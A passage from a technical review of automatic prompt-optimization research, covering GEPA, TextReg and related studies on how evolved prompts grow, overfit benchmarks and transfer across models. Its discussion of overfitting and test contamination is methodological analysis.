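A GEPA prompt can also grow when the search runs again. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran GEPA in two rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that a program can check. The first round used 200 rollouts on 12 hard tasks, and the second used another 200 on those tasks plus ten new ones. GPT-5.5 was both the agent and the reflection model. The system prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second.

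Much of the added text consists of lessons for individual tasks, three after the first round and five after the second. The lesson for the configure-git-webserver task gives the exact location of the file that the test checks for and tells the agent to read the test script first.

Each agent tried every task twice. This table shows successful trials after the first round, when GEPA had seen only the original 12 tasks:

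| System prompt | 12 original tasks (24 trials) | 10 new tasks (20 trials) | All 22 tasks (44 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 (62.5%) | 10 (50.0%) | 25 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 7 (35.0%) | 24 (54.5%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted to the original tasks. The text of the prompt supports this better than the scores do, because GEPA is only one trial behind the baseline overall and the three-trial difference on the new tasks could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, whose optimizer came first in the comparison.

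The search was scored on the same tasks it learned from, which encouraged lessons specific to those tasks. On IFBench, GEPA chooses among candidate prompts using separate validation requests. This may explain why its IFBench prompts contain traces of training requests but no instructions for solving a particular one.

Much of the text in a long prompt may have no effect. Upsun, a cloud-hosting company, reports that it removed about 80% of a prompt in its own system without any measured loss. This is a company's account of a single system, and its tests may have been too small to detect a slight loss. The same experiment would be easy to run on GEPA's IFBench prompts by deleting the rules about particular constraints and scoring the shortened prompts.

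### Penalizing long and narrow prompts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, try to prevent this growth during the search. They define a prompt's inefficiency as its length multiplied by the narrowness of its rules:

$$\mathcal{I}(p)=|p|_{\text{tok}}\cdot\big(1-\bar s(p)\big),\qquad \bar s(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(r_i)$$

Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in prompt $p$, and $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are its rules. The scope $s(r_i)$ is the average relevance of rule $r_i$ to the task's inputs, from 0 to 1. In an object-counting task, a rule to list every item before counting has a high scope, while a rule that tomatoes are vegetables has a low one. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10, and a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 has an inefficiency of 200.

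The ideal search would minimize the training error plus a multiple of this quantity:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(p)+\lambda\,\mathcal{I}(p)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the search would give up for a shorter or broader prompt. TextReg never computes this sum, because nobody can measure a rule's scope directly. Instead, it uses a language model's judgments in three stages.

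Before each rewrite, TextReg has a model sort the feedback into general rules, patches for particular cases and comments on style, and keeps only the general rules. It records how often each rule has come up, since a recurring correction is more likely to be general.

After the rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. It counts the tokens, and a model judges whether the rules have become narrower. If the prompt has grown by more than a set proportion, TextReg writes an instruction to compress it. If the rules have become narrower, TextReg writes an instruction to generalize or remove them.

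The next rewrite uses these instructions along with the new feedback. Correcting errors takes priority, so a useful rule can stay even if it makes the prompt longer.

Adding an empty rule to a prompt can improve its score under this formula. A prompt with one 20-token rule of scope 0.1 has an inefficiency of 18. Adding the universally relevant rule "Answer the question correctly", at about five tokens, raises the average scope to 0.55 and lowers the inefficiency to about 11, though the prompt is no more useful. This may matter little in practice because TextReg doesn't use the formula directly. A more practical risk is that the judging model rates an overgeneralized rule as broadly relevant. The rule to repeat every query, for example, applies to all requests but is relevant to few of them.

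Fu and colleagues evolved prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, puzzles about tracking three shuffled objects, and GSM8K. They tested the prompts on five- and seven-object versions of both puzzles and on two other arithmetic datasets. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions during the search, but the tests used four other models, so every score reflects a change of both data and model. This table gives the average accuracy over the six test datasets. The baseline is a fixed chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model reason step by step.

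| Test model | Chain-of-thought prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.9% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.7% | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 78.9% | 72.7% | 80.4% |

TextGrad scored below the chain-of-thought prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so ordinary optimization often made the prompt worse on unfamiliar data. TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of the 24, by an average of 5.5 points. Each optimizer's score is an average over four separate searches, so a lucky search is less likely to explain these results than most of the IFBench comparisons.

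TextReg beats the chain-of-thought prompt by an average of 4.6 points, but nearly three-quarters of that lead comes from the two Llama models on the shuffled-object puzzles. In the other 20 combinations of model and task, the average lead is 1.5 points.

Removing any one of the three stages lowered the average score on the harder puzzles with all four models. These experiments don't separate the penalty for length from the penalty for narrowness, so it is unclear whether shorter prompts are better in themselves. None of the datasets tests instruction following.

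### Which edits go with gains

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of edit that tend to help or hurt. Their main analysis covers 2,095 prompt revisions by DSPy's MIPROv2 optimizer, using five models and 11 benchmarks in five groups. GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity, irrelevant information and metacognition (advice that makes a model monitor its own reasoning). Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy after revisions that raised a feature's rating with the change after revisions that didn't.

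A simple comparison would be misleading because optimizers make different edits to different prompts. Gong and Wen therefore gave each revision a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{P(T=T_i)}{P(T=T_i\mid X_i)}$$

$T_i$ is 1 if the revision raised the feature and 0 if it didn't, and $X_i$ describes the starting point, including the prompt's length, the model, the dataset and the room for improvement. Suppose 30% of all revisions raise the feature, but 60% of those from one kind of starting point do. Each revision that raises the feature from that starting point then gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which keeps that starting point from dominating the comparison.

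Gong and Wen tested 60 pairings of a feature with a task group for associations. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, compared with three expected by chance, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both involve sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words. Revisions that added irrelevant information scored 6.0 points lower than other revisions, and revisions that added metacognitive advice scored 6.2 points higher.

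Edits that made prompts more complex tended to coincide with lower mathematics scores, but this pattern was not statistically significant after the correction. The models already solved 97% of the mathematics problems on average, so edits had much more room to lower scores than to raise them.

The two surviving results could still have other causes. An optimizer may add advice about checking after a series of failures, so the advice tends to appear in prompts that have been doing badly. The weights adjust for the prompt's current state but not for everything earlier in the search. Optimizers also change several things at once. If a revision adds a checking step and removes a confusing example, either change could have caused the gain, and no weighting of the data can separate their effects.

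GPT-4o's ratings are another weakness, because Gong and Wen found seven of the 19 correlations they expected between the ratings and simple measurements of the text, such as word counts. The grouping is also unclear in places, because the paper lists one dataset under commonsense reasoning but mentions it in a robustness check for the sequential tasks.

An experiment could settle the question by adding one sentence to a randomly chosen half of the prompts. For IFBench, the obvious sentence to test is an instruction to check each constraint. Gong and Wen's result supports trying it, although none of their 11 benchmarks measures instruction following.

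### Answers fixed and answers broken

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (October 2026) tracks which answers a new prompt fixes and which it breaks. Its optimizer has GPT-5 rewrite the prompt up to three times and, from the second rewrite on, normally shows GPT-5 which answers its last edit fixed and broke.

Of 19 runs, 17 returned an edited prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. The paper also gives this share as 61%, which doesn't match its averages. The validation examples are not fully independent, because GPT-5 receives their results as feedback.

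Twelve of the 19 runs used MMLU subjects, where gains were small. The other seven used IFBench, AIME, the privacy task PUPA, and Hearsay, where the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under American law. The last column gives the p-value from McNemar's test, calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark and task model | Validation gain | Test gain | Fixed | Broken | Test size | p-value |
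|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4o mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 | 42 | 0.75 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 42 | 0.01 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 | 38 | 0.34 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 38 | 0.002 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 49 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 49 | 1.00 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 1.00 |

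Some of these changes could be random. In a separate IFBench run with GPT-4o mini, the optimizer returned an unedited prompt, and scoring it twice changed one of 42 results. The edited prompt changed ten, so the new wording probably caused most of those changes. But new wording can also change borderline answers in both directions without improving the prompt, and a result of six answers fixed and four broken is consistent with that.

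GPT-4.1 Mini had a much stronger result, rising from 18 correct answers to 28, one of the largest gains from changing only the prompt in any IFBench experiment. The seed's task section was "Answer the user's request." The evolved version has the model list every constraint, plan an answer, and check the counts on a draft before giving the final response.

This works because the checker reads only the text after a marker. Before the marker, the model can write a draft and count its words without breaking any constraints. Zhou and Cheng's model had no space for a draft, which may be one reason none of their searches produced a statistically significant gain.

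The search also probably did not discover this strategy. Before the experiment, people wrote standing instructions telling GPT-5 that the task model has no hidden space for reasoning and does better when it writes out its working before the answer. The winning prompt came from the first rewrite, before GPT-5 had seen the effect of any edit. GPT-5 proposed no change in the second round, and its third version did no better on validation. A fair baseline would be a hand-written prompt with one sentence about drafting and checking before the marker.

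The test is also easier to prepare for than the full IFBench, because the checker supports only 32 of the 83 constraint types in IFEval and IFBench combined, and the optimization and test requests come from the same pool. Each configuration was run once.

The paper checks each of the 19 returned prompts for copied text by searching for eight-word sequences that also appear in the benchmark's data. Sixteen prompts had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false answer options. GPT-5's instructions also forbid reusing the scenario of any example, even with the names changed.

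This check rules out long verbatim copying but not paraphrase or short fragments. For example, it would miss the phrase "at least 39 sentences" in GEPA's prompt. Prompts can also fail on new examples without copying anything. For Hearsay, GPT-5 wrote a general six-step procedure that raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation score from 76% to 96%. On the test, the procedure fixed seven answers and broke six.

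A prompt can score much higher when it is optimized on the questions it will later be tested on. In a diagnostic run of an earlier version of the optimizer on Hearsay, the search raised the test score from 44 to 47 correct answers out of 64 when the test questions stayed hidden. When GPT-5 received those questions as feedback, the score rose to 61.

### Using a prompt on a different model

To test whether a company could keep its evolved prompts when it changes models, Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The table compares these prompts' gains over the seed prompts with the gains from prompts that GEPA evolved, without merging, with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

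| Benchmark | Gain with Qwen3-8B's prompts | Gain with GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +27.67 | +31.00 |
| PUPA | +11.48 | +15.90 |
| HoVer | +8.34 | +5.34 |
| AIME 2025 | +3.34 | +10.00 |
| IFBench | +2.04 | +4.93 |
| LiveBench-Math | +1.11 | +5.93 |

On average, the borrowed prompts raised scores by 9.00 points and the model's own prompts raised them by 12.19. About half of the gain from borrowed prompts came from HotpotQA, probably because a fuller description of the task helps any model.

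On IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 47.79% with the seed prompts, 49.83% with the borrowed prompts and 52.72% with its own. The borrowed prompts' gain amounts to six of the 294 requests, which could be chance. Agrawal and colleagues note that the borrowed prompts beat MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace on average, but Trace and the instruction-only version of MIPROv2 did better on IFBench.

On IFBench, the prompts worked about as well on GPT-4.1 Mini as on Qwen3-8B, where they had raised the score by only 1.71 points, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that they transferred badly. GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts may simply be better, because a stronger model wrote them. Testing those prompts on Qwen3-8B would help to show whether they are better in general or just suit GPT-4.1 Mini better.

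In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a simplified version of GEPA to evolve prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 for GPQA and for algebra proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They then tried the prompts on three other models and compared them with a detailed, hand-written chain-of-thought prompt meant to represent good practice.

All the published scores are multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions. On that basis, these are the numbers of correct answers:

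| Model | Algebra, hand-written | Algebra, evolved | GPQA, hand-written | GPQA, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 22 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 35 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 30 | 29 |

The hand-written prompt won on algebra with GLM 5 and on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pandey and colleagues, who describe their work as preliminary, conclude that the evolved prompts depend on habits specific to DeepSeek. But each win was by a single question, and the three models given the borrowed prompts got 169 answers right with the evolved prompts and 165 with the hand-written ones, so the results don't show that either kind is better.

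The hand-written prompt may not be fully independent of the evolved one either. Pandey and colleagues say that evolution introduced a procedure for handling false statements, but the hand-written algebra prompt has a section with the same title.

Comparing the final prompts with the search's own starting prompt better shows how much of the improvement transferred. With DeepSeek, evolution raised the total from 65 to 70 correct answers out of 72. With the three other models together, the total rose from 162 to 169 out of 216, an average gain per model of a little under half of DeepSeek's. The final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones and included specialist advice, such as when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the extra advice didn't change the totals, which stayed at 18 on algebra and 29 on GPQA.
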